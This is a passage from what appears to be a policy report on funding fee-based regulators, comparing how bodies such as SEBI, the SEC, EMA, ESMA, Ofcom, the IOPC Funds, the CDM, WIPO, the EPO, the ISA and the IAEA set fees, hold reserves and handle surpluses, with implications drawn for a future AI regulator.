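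Another weakness is that SEBI calculates its surplus after paying its expenses and gives up 75% of what is left, so it has a reason to spend more. Higher spending also raises the ceiling on its reserve. The amended law partly guards against this by requiring the central government to approve SEBI's yearly plan for capital spending. SEBI disliked that condition too, and it gives the government a way to put pressure on the regulator.

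The Securities Markets Code, a bill the government introduced in December 2025 to replace three older laws, keeps the rule of putting 25% of the surplus in a reserve and transferring the rest (Tiwari and Dhoot, 2025, *New market code may constrain Sebi funding*). Tyagi had left SEBI by then, but he was still arguing against the transfer in *Impinging upon regulator's autonomy* (2025). A parliamentary committee reported on the bill on July 23, 2026, and asked for many changes, but none of the main ones listed in *The Securities Markets Code, 2025* (Joseph, 2026) concerns the surplus.

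### Balancing fees over time

In New Zealand, charging more than a service costs raises the constitutional problem SEBI's defenders pointed to. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Setting fees and levies* explains that an agency with a legal power to charge a fee can charge only what the service costs unless an Act allows more, because anything above that is a tax and needs Parliament's explicit approval. Forecasts can still be wrong, so many agencies keep a memorandum account, a running record of how far their fees have exceeded or fallen short of costs. They can lower the fee if the account shows a surplus and can often raise it to recover a deficit, although some laws limit how far back they may go.

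In the worked example, the account would show a surplus of $10 million after the first year and a deficit of $9 million after the second. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Administering fees and levies* recommends publishing the opening balance, the year's movements, the closing balance and what the agency is doing to smooth its fees. It also advises agencies to consider separate accounts for fees charged under different laws. Separate accounts make it harder to hide a surplus from one group of payers behind a deficit from another.

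A memorandum account holds no cash, so someone has to cover a deficit until later fees repay it. The government can do this for a New Zealand agency, but a regulator without such a backer also needs a cash reserve.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, used to carry its balance forward automatically. *Decision (EU) 2019/685 of the European Central Bank* (2019) set its fees for 2019 at €576 million, the estimated cost of that year's supervision adjusted for the surplus or deficit from 2018.

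Later that year the ECB stopped charging in advance. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/2155 of the European Central Bank* (2019), it bills banks after the year has ended, when it knows the actual cost. It collected the fees for 2025, €690.0 million, in the second quarter of 2026. According to *Total annual fees*, €245,194 of that came from adjustments for earlier periods, mostly recalculated bills. If a bank fails to pay, the ECB adds the unpaid amount to the next year's total.

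Billing for actual costs prevents nearly all surpluses, but the regulator has to spend the money long before it receives the fees. A central bank can easily do that. A new agency that spent $100 million a year and received its fees at the end of the following April would need about $133 million to cover the 16 months before its first payment, more than three times the reserve in the earlier example. This method also doesn't limit what the regulator spends, so someone else would still need to approve its budget. The ECB's fees rose by a fifth between 2019 and 2025, partly because it took on new duties.

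### Whether a reserve weakens democratic control

The House Appropriations Committee called the SEC's fund "a slush fund without any congressional oversight". The SEC does have a duty to notify Congress, but the committee's concern is legitimate. An elected legislature controls an agency partly by deciding what it may spend, and a reserve lets the agency start a project that the legislature would have refused.

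A ceiling limits the money at stake. The SEC could add up to $50 million a year to its reserve fund, about 2% of its current budget. It also had to report each use to Congress within days, so Congress could block the next one, as it showed when it cut the fund. With such limits agreed in advance, a legislature gives up little control, and the regulator can act in a crisis without the kind of delay that held up the SEC's hiring after Enron.

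However, the SEC's reporting was not clear enough to settle the matter. By late 2016, a House committee memo put total spending from the fund at $205 million, but Bloomberg Law found only $116.7 million in the agency's annual reports. The two figures may count commitments and payments differently. A yearly statement like the one New Zealand recommends would have made the difference easier to explain.

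House appropriators objected more to the SEC's discretion over its reserve fund than to the amount of money. Their 2016 bill would have abolished the fund and added $50 million to the SEC's regular budget, and they argued in the accompanying report that reserves should be for disasters and other crises. They were largely right on this point, since Dodd-Frank let the SEC decide what was necessary, and computer upgrades are a foreseeable cost. A law limiting the fund to fee shortfalls, emergencies and listed long-term projects would have met much of their objection.

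The regular budget can also hold spare money. In June 2025, the month before Congress abolished the fund, the SEC requested about $100 million more for 2026 than it expected to need, an amount equal to the fund's ceiling. The SEC said the extra could pay for absorbing the body that oversees auditors, which Congress was considering, or for "any other initiative that might arise". It also asked to keep the money until it was spent. Congress later approved the full $2.149 billion, so it did vote on the spare money. But the request did not put that money in a separate fund with its own ceiling, which makes it harder for legislators to track than the reserve fund was.

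## Giving the power to set fee rates to another body

Many fee-funded regulators set their own fee rates. *Financial resources*, an OECD chapter on the results of its 2021 survey, reports that 43% of the 41 fee-charging regulators covered set the level themselves, 45% proposed it to a parliament or ministry, and 12% had no direct role. *The governance of sector regulators*, an OECD chapter based on 2018 data from a larger group, reports that roughly half set the fee themselves and many others proposed it for approval.

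The OECD advises against letting regulators set such fees without arm's-length oversight. But a regulator that sets its own rates may still need outside approval for its budget. In the 2021 survey, 91% of regulators submitted their costs to a legislature or budget authority for approval. At most five or six did not, so at least a dozen of the roughly 18 that set their own fees must have had an outside body review their costs first.

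### What separation adds

Whoever sets the fee rate has little discretion if another body has fixed the total to be collected and any surplus goes back to the payers. A regulator that deliberately underestimated the fee base would collect too much, but it would then owe the excess to next year's payers.

The bill must still be divided among firms. Suppose two AI developers have equal revenue, one uses three times as much computing power as the other, and together they owe $20 million. Each pays $10 million if fees are based on revenue. If fees are based on computing power, the heavier user pays $15 million and the other pays $5 million. A regulator that could switch between these bases could reward or punish a firm by $5 million without changing its own budget. Meta's and TikTok's lawsuits over how the European Commission counted their users were about this kind of power.

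If nobody has fixed the total, an outside rate-setter protects payers from a sudden rate increase, but the regulator still gains when the industry grows. The rate-setter can lower the rate at its next review, but the regulator collects the extra revenue until then. If the fee base grows by 20% a year and reviews come every three years, a regulator that collects $100 million in the first year collects $120 million in the second and $144 million in the third. Over the three years, that is $64 million more than under a constant budget.

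### Legislators who set fees for medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the whole EU, and fees from drug companies cover most of its costs. The European Parliament and the Council set these fees in *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024). The fee for an application for a medicine with a new active substance is €865,200, of which EMA passes €534,800 to the national authorities whose experts do much of the assessment.

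The European Commission can change the fees charged by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA tracks its costs and reports them every year to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU's Court of Auditors. Every three years, starting in 2026 at the earliest, EMA's director sends the Commission a report recommending which fees to raise or lower. EMA's management board must adopt the report first, and EMA must publish it. The Commission can ask for more evidence. It then consults national experts and adopts a delegated act with the new amounts. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, or four if either asks for more time. If either objects, the old fees stay in force. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to change the fees.

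EMA can report early if its costs or duties change significantly. The law requires objective and verifiable figures, which helps the legislators, but nearly all the figures come from EMA and the national authorities.

The legislators have a stake in the result because higher fees reduce what EMA needs from the EU budget and help pay the member governments' own authorities. Citeline's *EU Ministers Back Greater Role For Member States In Updating EMA Fees* reports that, while the law was being negotiated, the Council wanted to give EMA's management board, where the member states sit, a bigger role in future fee changes. Citeline's *EMA Fees* reports that a committee of the Parliament wanted a "transparent evaluation" of workload and costs, but also insisted on sufficient funding.

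This procedure controls the price of each service but not the total that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects. EMA's *Budget 2026* (2025) forecasts €563.2 million from fees, about 91% of the agency's income. Fees brought in €441.8 million in 2024, although part of the increase must come from the new fee law, which took effect between those years. More than half of the 2026 fee income should come from annual fees on medicines that are already authorised. Each additional medicine authorised in the EU therefore brings EMA another annual fee, at least until the next revision, whereas the FDA divides the same total among more payers when it approves another product.

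EMA's budget can change with its fee revenue within a year. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Minutes of the 132nd meeting of the Management Board* (2026), both fee revenue and payments to the member states were above plan in June. If the trend held, EMA would ask the board to amend the 2026 budget to match. Some of the extra revenue pays for the work of handling more applications, but having another body set the fee rates has not made EMA's budget independent of industry size.

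### An executive that sets fees for a financial supervisor

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) directly supervises several kinds of financial firm, including credit rating agencies. The European Parliament and the Council let the European Commission set the fees these firms pay.

In 2026 the European Commission adopted an act setting the fees ESMA charges companies that rate businesses on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. ESMA first gave the Commission an overview of the market, a list of possible fees and a proposed method for calculating them, according to the Commission's notes to the act. The Commission published a draft for comment in January, consulted national experts on March 26 and adopted the act on April 24. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts ESG rating Delegated Regulations on fees and fines* (2026) describes the draft and its adoption. The act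 then went to Parliament and the Council and took effect on July 31, the day after its publication, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing ESG Ratings Regulation* (2026).

Under the act, fees should in principle cover all of ESMA's necessary spending on these firms, including reimbursements to national authorities for their help. The Commission therefore has little freedom to underfund ESMA by setting low rates. It could still dispute which costs are necessary, but it relies on ESMA to identify them.

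Delay is a bigger problem, because each new group of firms needs its own fee rules. On January 1, 2026, ESMA took over supervising EU firms that endorse financial benchmarks from outside the EU. The Commission had published draft fees the previous July, according to A&O Shearman's *EC consults on draft Delegated Regulation on fees payable to ESMA* (2025). It adopted them in October, but they did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until February 11, six weeks after ESMA took over, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on fees payable to ESMA under Benchmark Regulation* (2026).

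The European Commission also had to amend a 2022 fee act to cover consolidated tape providers, which combine trading data from many markets into a single feed. The acts are so detailed that one amendment specifies what happens to the fee when a credit rating agency withdraws its application. A supervisor could settle such matters itself in a few weeks.

### The British Treasury and Ofcom

In Britain the finance ministry has more influence over total fees than over fee rates. Under the Treasury's rulebook, Managing Public Money, public bodies are supposed to charge what a service costs, and a department needs the Treasury's agreement to do otherwise. Ofcom, the communications regulator, must also keep its spending within a limit agreed with the government.

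Within that limit, Ofcom sets the rate for telecoms companies itself. The Communications Act 2003 lets Ofcom charge them only under principles it has already published. The levy is budget-first, because each spring Ofcom publishes a tariff, set as a percentage of turnover, that should cover the coming year's costs. After the year ends, it publishes what it collected and spent, and carries the difference forward into later charges.

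The Treasury has a more direct interest in fees for the use of radio frequencies. Ofcom collects the fees and passes most of the money to the government. It may keep enough to pay for managing the frequencies, but only under principles that the Treasury has approved. Whatever Ofcom keeps reduces what the Treasury receives, so the Treasury has a reason to hold Ofcom's budget down even when the work justifies a larger one.

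### A regulator that approves another regulator's budget

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It draws up its own budget, but the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee that pays for it. The fee falls mainly on listed companies, not on the auditors, and is proportional to the companies' market value. The Board submits a draft budget in the summer, the SEC's staff respond, and the SEC votes late in the year.

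The SEC understands auditing better than a finance ministry would, and it receives none of the fee. However, it supervises the Board's other work, so it can use the budget to press for changes in how the Board inspects auditors.

| Who decides | Main source of information | What it could gain | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council (EMA) | EMA's yearly figures and three-yearly report | Higher fees spare the EU budget and pay national authorities | The old fees continue |
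| Commission (ESMA) | ESMA's proposal and a public consultation | Higher fees reduce the need for public money | The old act continues, and new kinds of firm may have no fee |
| Treasury (Ofcom) | Ofcom's plans and published accounts | A smaller Ofcom budget can leave more for the government | The Treasury can withhold its consent |
| SEC (audit regulator) | The Board's draft budget and the SEC's own expertise | No money, but influence over the Board | The Board carries on under its last approved budget |

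### The case for an outside rate-setter and the case against

According to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Funding*, a regulator should have enough funding, and the way it receives that funding should not distort its decisions. Letting another body set the fee rate can reduce this distortion but can also make a shortage more likely.

The argument for having another body set fee rates is that a regulator knows its own costs best and can therefore exaggerate them. Firms that depend on its decisions may not want to challenge the bill. Even an honest regulator tends to think its work deserves more money, and if it sets the rate, it doesn't have to persuade anyone.

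Opponents reply that whoever sets the rate can underfund the regulator or use the fees to raise money for something else. The OECD warns that a government that controls fees may weaken a regulator by cutting its resources, and notes that regulators have more freedom when they set fees themselves within criteria laid down in law. The danger is greater if the government owns a company in the sector. Firms can also lobby the rate-setter, which may know too little about the regulator's work to judge their complaints.

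For 38% of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD's 2021 survey, fee income could go to purposes other than funding the regulator, usually the central government's budget. A large majority of those regulators said this had happened several times in the previous five years. It was less common where the law tied fees to costs. A finance ministry that controls the rate and keeps the surplus has a reason to set the rate high, though the survey does not show that these governments set high rates for that reason.

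A mechanical formula, like the one that ties the SEC's own fee to its appropriation, leaves less room for either abuse. But someone still has to decide what a new kind of supervision should cost before the formula can divide that cost among the payers.

### What went wrong with the medicines fees

EMA's experience suggests a more ordinary danger: an outside rate-setter may leave rates unchanged for too long. The Commission's evaluation of the old fee system, completed in 2019, found that fees covered costs overall without greatly exceeding them, but many individual fees bore little relation to the cost of the work. In a typical year, fees for changes to authorised human medicines raised €72 million, while the work cost EMA and the national authorities €18 million. Fees for new medicine applications raised €27.5 million, while the work cost €50 million.

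The only regular revision under the old rules was an adjustment for inflation, which raised the fees that were too high along with those that were too low. Since its report on EMA's 2006 accounts, the Court of Auditors had been asking for payments to national authorities to reflect their costs. For most procedures, these authorities received half the fee. The law that replaced this arrangement did not apply until January 2025.

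Some of the resistance came from national authorities. While the Commission was preparing the reform, they complained that cost-based fees would reduce their income from human medicines when they were already stretched. Their concern about workload was fair, and some of their other work for EMA was unpaid. But they were also defending fees that, for some procedures, brought them almost three times what the work cost. A designer worried about lobbying over the rate should therefore consider everyone who receives a share of the fee as well as those who pay it.

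The new system is better but still slow. The European Union's fee tables assumed inflation of 1.2% for 2024. The Commission told EMA's board that it plans to use the actual inflation figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 in fees that should apply from January 2027.

### Dividing the work

These cases suggest that the regulator should estimate its own costs, because nobody else has the information. It should estimate them for each activity as well as for the whole agency, since EMA's total looked sound but its individual fees did not. A separate body should then approve the total, and it should not keep any surplus or receive part of the fee. This would rule out a finance ministry on the British spectrum model and national authorities on the European one.

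Once the regulator's total budget is fixed, a published formula can set the fee rate each year without another vote. The law should specify the fee base and who forecasts it, so that the regulator cannot shift charges between firms unnoticed. Belgium's energy regulator used to convert yearly amounts set by royal decree into a charge per unit of electricity and gas. According to the OECD, since 2022 the finance ministry has instead collected an excise duty and paid the regulator up to a budget approved by parliament. Either arrangement can keep energy sales from determining the regulator's budget, as long as the total is firmly capped.

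An auditor should compare the estimates with the actual costs every year and report to the body that approves the total. An audit cannot replace that approval. Ireland's utilities regulator sets its budget and levy without the government's consent, and the state auditor checks its accounts and reports to a parliamentary committee. The auditor can find misspent money, but only after firms have paid for a budget that nobody outside the regulator approved.

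Regulators need a faster way to set fees for new kinds of work. The European Medicines Agency's board may set a fee for a scientific service that the law does not list, as long as the amount stays between a legal minimum and maximum and the European Commission agrees. An AI regulator could do the same when a new kind of model needs a new kind of test, and the fee could lapse after a year or two unless the approving body confirms it.

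The approving body could still deprive the regulator of funds by failing to decide. The law should therefore let the last approved total continue, adjusted for inflation, until the body approves a new one. With inflation of 2.5%, a regulator whose last budget was $100 million would have $102.5 million to spend, and the formula would set the fee rate to raise that amount.

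## What fee-funded international bodies have done without a legislature

An international organisation has no parliament to set its budget and no treasury to cover its shortfalls. Its closest equivalent to a legislature is the assembly of all its member states, which usually approves the budget. Five of the six bodies in the table charge industry and answer only to their member states. The sixth, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), relies on assessed contributions, which member states must pay under an agreed scale.

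| Body | What industry pays | Share of income | Who fixes the total | Who fixes the rate | Where a surplus goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Compensation Funds | A levy per tonne of oil received | Nearly all | Assembly | Total divided by tonnes | Refunds or lower levies |
| Clean Development Mechanism | A fee per carbon credit | Nearly all | Its own board | Meeting of states | Its trust fund, later partly its successor |
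| World Intellectual Property Organization | Filing fees | About 96% | Assemblies | Assemblies | Reserve |
| European Patent Office | Application and renewal fees | Nearly all | Council of states | Council of states | Kept by the Office |
| International Seabed Authority | A fixed charge per contract, perhaps royalties later | About a fifth | Assembly | Assembly and a smaller council | Credited to states |
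| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nothing | None | General Conference | Scale agreed by states | Credited to states |

### An oil levy that starts from the sum needed

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) come closest to an international budget-first levy. They pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover the damage. Companies and public bodies pay into the main fund, the 1992 Fund, if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year, according to IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026).

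The Fund's founding convention requires the Assembly to estimate each year's spending and income before it decides how much to levy, as IOPC Funds (2024) explain. For 2025 the Assembly settled on £8 million for administration and smaller claims. IOPC Funds (2025) show how the secretariat turned that into a rate, using the oil that payers received in 2024:

£8,000,000 ÷ 1,445,223,684 tonnes = £0.0055355 per tonne

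A refinery that received ten million tonnes therefore owed about £55,000. If oil traffic had been 10% higher, the rate per tonne would have been lower and the Fund would still have collected £8 million. The total levy depends on expected claims and costs, and was zero for 2020, £12.2 million for 2021 and £13 million for 2024.

The Fund opens a separate account for each big spill, and the secretariat divides the cost according to how much oil each company received in the year before the spill. A company that later stops importing oil still owes its share, so the Fund does not lose that money when a large payer leaves the market. Once the last claim is settled, the Fund returns any surplus to the payers in proportion to what they paid, so the secretariat has nothing to gain from collecting too much. After the tanker Erika broke up off France in 1999, the Fund levied £118 million and later returned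 £51.2 million. Refunds are slow, and the Fund did not return the second half of the Erika money until 2014.

The states have also limited how much of the levy falls on a dominant payer. The Supplementary Fund, a second fund for very large spills, based its 2006 levy on oil received in 2005, and Japan accounted for 31.64% of that oil. The treaty capped any country's share of contributions at 20%, so Japanese companies paid about 37% less per tonne and everyone else paid about 17% more. As under the EU's Digital Services Act, the cap changed who paid but not the total. It lapsed in 2010, once the fund's members together received more than a billion tonnes of oil a year.

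The weak point is the fee base, because member governments must report how much oil each company received and many don't. IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025) lists 30 states with reports outstanding, eight of them for five years or more. The 99.58% payment rate in the same record covers only contributions the Fund has levied. If a government never reports a company's oil, that company may receive no bill, and companies elsewhere then pay more per tonne.

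The Assembly has responded by letting the Fund's Director send invoices based on estimates, including for past years, according to Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*. The Assembly can also delay compensation the Fund owes a defaulting government. One delegation objected in November 2025 that the conventions give no basis for such delays.

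The IOPC Funds are good evidence that an assembly can run a budget-first levy for decades. They are weaker evidence about pressure on a regulator, because they pay compensation and don't license, inspect or ban anything, so their Director never has to make a decision that would shrink the oil trade.

### A fee on every carbon credit

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) had to make decisions that cut its own fee base. It was set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and gave projects in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Richer countries could use the credits to meet their emission targets. An Executive Board of ten members and ten alternates registers the projects and issues the credits, supported by staff from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC).

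The states set the fee in 2005, at their first meeting under the Kyoto Protocol. According to UNFCCC's *Additional guidance related to registration fee*, a project pays $0.10 for each of its first 15,000 credits in a year and $0.20 for each additional credit, so a project with a million credits in a year owes $198,500. The rates had not changed twenty years later. The Executive Board, however, approves its own budget. The states review its annual report and can give it instructions, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2025).

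By October 2008 the fees had brought in $30.9 million for the year, and UNFCCC's *Status of income and expenditure to support CDM activities* (2008) called the CDM "self financing". The later figures in the table come from UNFCCC (2011), UNFCCC (2022) and UNFCCC's *Status of CDM-MAP 2024–2025 implementation*.

| Period | Fee income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $33.7m | $29.4m |
| January to September 2011 | $55.7m | $27.0m |
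| 2021 | $22.3m | $14.5m |
| 2023 | $8.9m | $11.4m |
| 2024 | $3.7m | $7.6m |
| 2025 | $1.3m | $7.7m |

The Board had expected $33.2 million for all of 2011 and collected far more than that in nine months. The market then collapsed. *More Resources* (2024), a study of how fee income changed the UNFCCC secretariat, reports that the price of a credit fell from €12 in early 2011 to €0.40 two years later. Fee income held up for longer than the price because the fee depended on the number of credits, and projects kept requesting them. The Board issued about 137 million credits in the year to August 2022, but only 6 million in the eleven months to July 2025.

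Spending changed much less than income. Between 2023 and 2025, fees fell by 86% and spending by a third. In the boom, the secretariat could not find enough qualified staff to use the money. In the slump, it could draw on savings, including $45 million that the Board had put in reserve in 2009. That reserve alone would cover nearly six years of spending at the 2025 rate.

A budget-first levy would have worked better in the boom but worse in the slump. At the pace of early 2011, a fee of about half the actual rate would have covered that year's budget. In 2025 the Board issued 7.3 million credits and spent $7.7 million, so a fee set to cover spending would have been about $1.06 per credit. Buyers on the UN's online platform have paid an average of $1.62. A fee that took two-thirds of that price would probably have ended what remained of the market, so the reserve was the better safeguard in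 the slump.

The reserve also let the secretariat put off adjusting. *More Resources* finds that the secretariat made deep staff cuts only in late 2015, more than two years after the price crash. In the meantime, it wrote new rules that few projects used and set up regional offices to find more projects. It also lent $3.7 million to project developers and expected only about half of the 63 loans to be repaid in full.

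### Whether the fees led the Board to issue credits

The CDM lost money when it rejected a project. Large projects paid their first year's fee, up to $350,000, in advance at registration. UNFCCC documents record that the Board proposed to the states that rejected projects be refunded everything above $30,000. Under that rule, rejecting the million-credit project would mean refunding $168,500 immediately and losing the fees for later years.

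The most expensive decision concerned HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make a common refrigerant. Nineteen projects earned more than 80 million credits a year for destroying it, worth an estimated €800 million, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Who has a conflict of interest in the HFC-23 case?* (2010). The campaign group wanted the Board to accept a revision that would cut those credits by more than 90%. At $0.20 per credit, the fees came to about $16 million a year, nearly half of the CDM's fee income in 2010.

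The CDM's Board tightened the HFC-23 rules in November 2011. That counts against the idea that fees dictated its decisions, but the CDM then had more money than it could spend. The Board might have acted differently if money had been short.

Carbon Market Watch was worried about a different and much larger interest, in the credits themselves. Board members are supposed to act in a personal capacity, but many also worked for governments whose countries sold or bought credits. The HFC-23 credits were worth more than fifty times the fees on them. Carbon Market Watch's *Code of Conduct* found that only four of 47 Board meeting reports noted a conflict of interest. The Board then adopted a code that left each member to use "personal discretion" to judge whether a conflict existed, which Climate Action Network ridiculed in *CDM reform on governance*. The members' own financial interest in the fees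 was small. In 2025 the CDM spent about $470,000 on their travel and office support, 6% of its total spending.

The secretariat's staff had more at stake, since their jobs depended on the fees. *More Resources* shows that they gradually took over work that independent experts had done, such as writing and assessing the methods for calculating credits. According to the study, this probably made new methods less strict but revisions of existing ones stricter. One interviewee said the secretariat had pushed much less for new rules and powers under Joint Implementation than under the CDM. Joint Implementation was a sister scheme that never earned much in fees.

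Fee income made the secretariat larger, more influential and slow to shrink. The evidence doesn't support the usual, broader criticism, because nobody has shown that the Board issued a credit in order to collect the fee.

The states eventually took control of the surplus. They moved $40 million to the CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement in 2021, and at their meeting in Belém in November 2025 they agreed to move another $26.8 million, which Carbon Pulse's *COP30* (2025) reported as nearly $30 million. That left about $42 million in the trust fund, before liabilities, for a mechanism the states have decided to close.

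### Patent fees that spare governments money

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, runs systems that let people apply for patents, trade marks and designs in many countries through a single application. WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance* projects income of 945 million Swiss francs and spending of 885 million for 2026 and 2027. About 96% of the income comes from fees, and international patent applications bring in roughly three-quarters of the total. The basic fee for an international patent application has been 1,330 francs since 2008, and only the member states can change it.

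WIPO charges a fixed fee on each application, so its collections grow with the number of applications, as with any open levy. The amount it can spend is more stable, because member states approve a total every two years and any income above it goes into a reserve. The reserve's target is about a quarter of two years' spending, or roughly 220 million francs at present. The planned surplus of 60 million for a single budget period would cover more than a quarter of that. Reserves can exceed the target and have done so for years, and member states have let WIPO spend part of the excess on buildings and computer systems.

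Industry growth can also raise a budget before the next vote. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget 2026/27* includes "flexibility formulas" that let spending change when the number of applications differs from the plan. This is reasonable where each application creates work, but it ties part of the budget to the market.

Governments benefit when fee revenue rises because they can contribute less, and a state that pays almost nothing towards a budget has little financial reason to question its size. In 2017 WIPO proposed cutting governments' contributions by 10%, to less than 5% of its revenue (Saez, 2017, *WIPO Proposes 10 Percent Cut In Governments’ Annual Contributions*). A year later its leadership was looking for ways to rely less on patent applications (New, 2018, *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT*).

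The effect on WIPO's decisions is probably slight, because national and regional offices, not WIPO, decide whether an invention deserves a patent. The overseers of one of these offices have a direct interest in those decisions.

### Overseers who earn more when the office grants more

The European Patent Office (EPO) examines patent applications for 39 European countries. An Administrative Council controls its budget and fees. Each member state has a seat on the council, usually held by the head of its national patent office.

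A patent holder must pay a renewal fee each year to keep a patent in force. According to us-patent.info's *Patent Renewal Fees in Europe*, the European Patent Office (EPO) keeps the whole fee while it is still examining an application. After it grants the patent, the holder pays each national office separately, and each office passes half on to the EPO.

Suppose an application costs €1,000 a year to keep alive. After the grant, the owner maintains the patent in five countries at €400 each.

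| Outcome | EPO receives each year | National offices receive each year |
|---|---|---|
| Still under examination | €1,000 | €0 |
| Granted | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Refused | €0 | €0 |

With these invented figures, the EPO loses €1,000 a year by refusing the patent but gains nothing by hurrying. The national offices earn only from patents that the EPO has granted, so they want it to grant patents and to do so quickly. Their representatives also control the EPO's fees, approve its budget and appoint its president. National medicines authorities in the EU had a similar interest in the fees they shared with the European Medicines Agency, but they did not control that agency's fees.

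The participating states set the renewal fees for the European patent with unitary effect, a single patent covering many EU countries, and share the revenue equally with the European Patent Office. *Innovation, not the income of national patent offices must be key factor* (Kluwer Patent blogger, 2015) quotes a European Commission spokeswoman warning that high fees would amount to the national offices "clawing back" what companies saved. The Commission and business groups favoured a fee based on the cost of renewing a patent in the four countries where owners did so most often. The states chose that level in June 2015, with the Commission and the fee payers watching closely, even though they had an interest in a higher fee.

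In December 2025 the Council raised many of the EPO's fees by about 5% from April 2026. The European search fee rose from €1,520 to €1,595 and the examination fee from €1,915 to €2,010, according to Boult Wade Tennant's *Increases in official fees at the EPO effective 1 April 2026*. Renewal fees also increased, two years after the previous rise, according to Fish & Richardson's *European Patent Office to Raise Key Official Fees Effective April 1, 2026*.

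The flaw is in the oversight, because if the EPO began granting patents too freely, the people best placed to stop it would have to give up income for their own offices. None of this proves that examiners approve weak patents for the money. An examiner gains nothing personally from a renewal fee, and the EPO's reputation depends on refusing bad applications.

### Royalties from the seabed

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires it to organise that mining and to protect the marine environment from it. States and companies with an exploration contract pay the ISA a fixed annual charge, which had risen to $80,000 by 2022. About thirty contracts bring in some $2.4 million a year, roughly a fifth of the ISA's budget, which was around $11 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Most of the rest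 comes from member states.

The ISA's current charge depends on the number of contracts, not the value of the seabed, so its stake in the industry is small. Royalties would increase that stake. One proposal in the negotiations over mining rules would start royalties at 2% of the metal's value and raise them to 6%. At 6%, a mine that produced $1 billion worth of metal a year would owe $60 million annually, more than five times the ISA's budget.

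Environmental groups argue that an agency that stands to gain income from mining can't judge fairly whether mining should start. Article 173 of the treaty gives their argument some support, because it says the administrative costs of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) are paid first from its funds and member states may share what is left. Once mining began, the secretariat would have a secure income, and governments could stop paying contributions and might receive money, so both would have a reason to want the first mine.

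Royalties would not automatically enlarge the secretariat, because the Assembly would still set its budget on the advice of a Finance Committee that decides by consensus. If the Assembly kept the budget at $11 million, the ISA's budget elasticity would be zero however much metal was mined. But a 1994 agreement guarantees the five largest contributors seats on that committee only until the ISA can cover its own expenses. The governments with the strongest reason to watch its costs would therefore lose their guaranteed seats just as the royalties arrived.

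The ISA has collected no royalties so far. In July 2025 its Council, the smaller body that negotiates the mining rules, ended another session without agreeing on them, and nearly forty countries wanted mining paused or banned. Earlier that year The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold ISA exploration contracts, had applied to the United States, which has not joined the Convention, for permission to mine in international waters. An applicant who can turn to another authority puts pressure on the ISA even before it collects any royalties, much as US banks could pressure a supervisor by changing their charter.

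### The IAEA's flat budgets and late payers

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, and it draws up safety standards. It charges the nuclear industry nothing. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, proposes a regular budget, recently above €400 million a year, to the General Conference of all members, which approves it or sends it back. The member states then divide the bill using a scale based on the United Nations scale, which depends mainly on national income, so opening or closing reactors does not in itself change what a country pays.

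This completely removes the agency's financial stake in the industry's growth, but it does not make the agency neutral, because its Statute also requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy.

The drawback has been that the budget does not grow with the workload. From the mid-1980s until 2003, member states held the IAEA to zero growth after inflation, while the amount of nuclear material its inspectors had to account for kept rising. The agency filled gaps with voluntary contributions, which donors can tie to the projects they prefer. This left it dependent on a few governments instead of on industry.

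The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual ever contributed to its regulator's fee income. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach the contributions due for the previous two years. A country with a quarter share of a €400 million budget could therefore owe almost €200 million, nearly half a year's spending, and still vote.

Late payment is common wherever states pay by assessment. On May 15, 2026, the UNFCCC secretariat was still owed €24.3 million of the €41.1 million due for that year's core budget, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026). At least 148 parties had not paid in full, and another €15.8 million was outstanding from earlier years. The secretariat meanwhile held tens of millions of dollars in unspent CDM fees, which the states had reserved for carbon markets.

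### What the assemblies did and could not do

Assemblies have handled the routine work of a legislature fairly well. In November 2025 the IOPC Funds' Assembly approved the previous year's accounts after hearing from an outside auditor. It also passed an administrative budget of £5.9 million and raised the Fund's working capital to £19 million, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. The CDM is the exception. Its states fixed the fee but let the Board decide how much to spend, and they lost control of the total, as parliaments did when they wrote a rate into law.

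Member states' scrutiny of the budget was more limited than their role in approving it. When WIPO's budget committee reviewed the draft for 2026 and 2027, it agreed mostly on changes to presentation, such as moving performance indicators between annexes, though it did ask the secretariat to review a target for unit costs, according to WIPO documents. Izquierdo, a lawyer at American University, describes members asking for more financial detail and being offered further dialogue. Members argued most over whether the budget should mention the UN's development goals. Delegates who fly in for a week have less time and fewer staff than a congressional committee.

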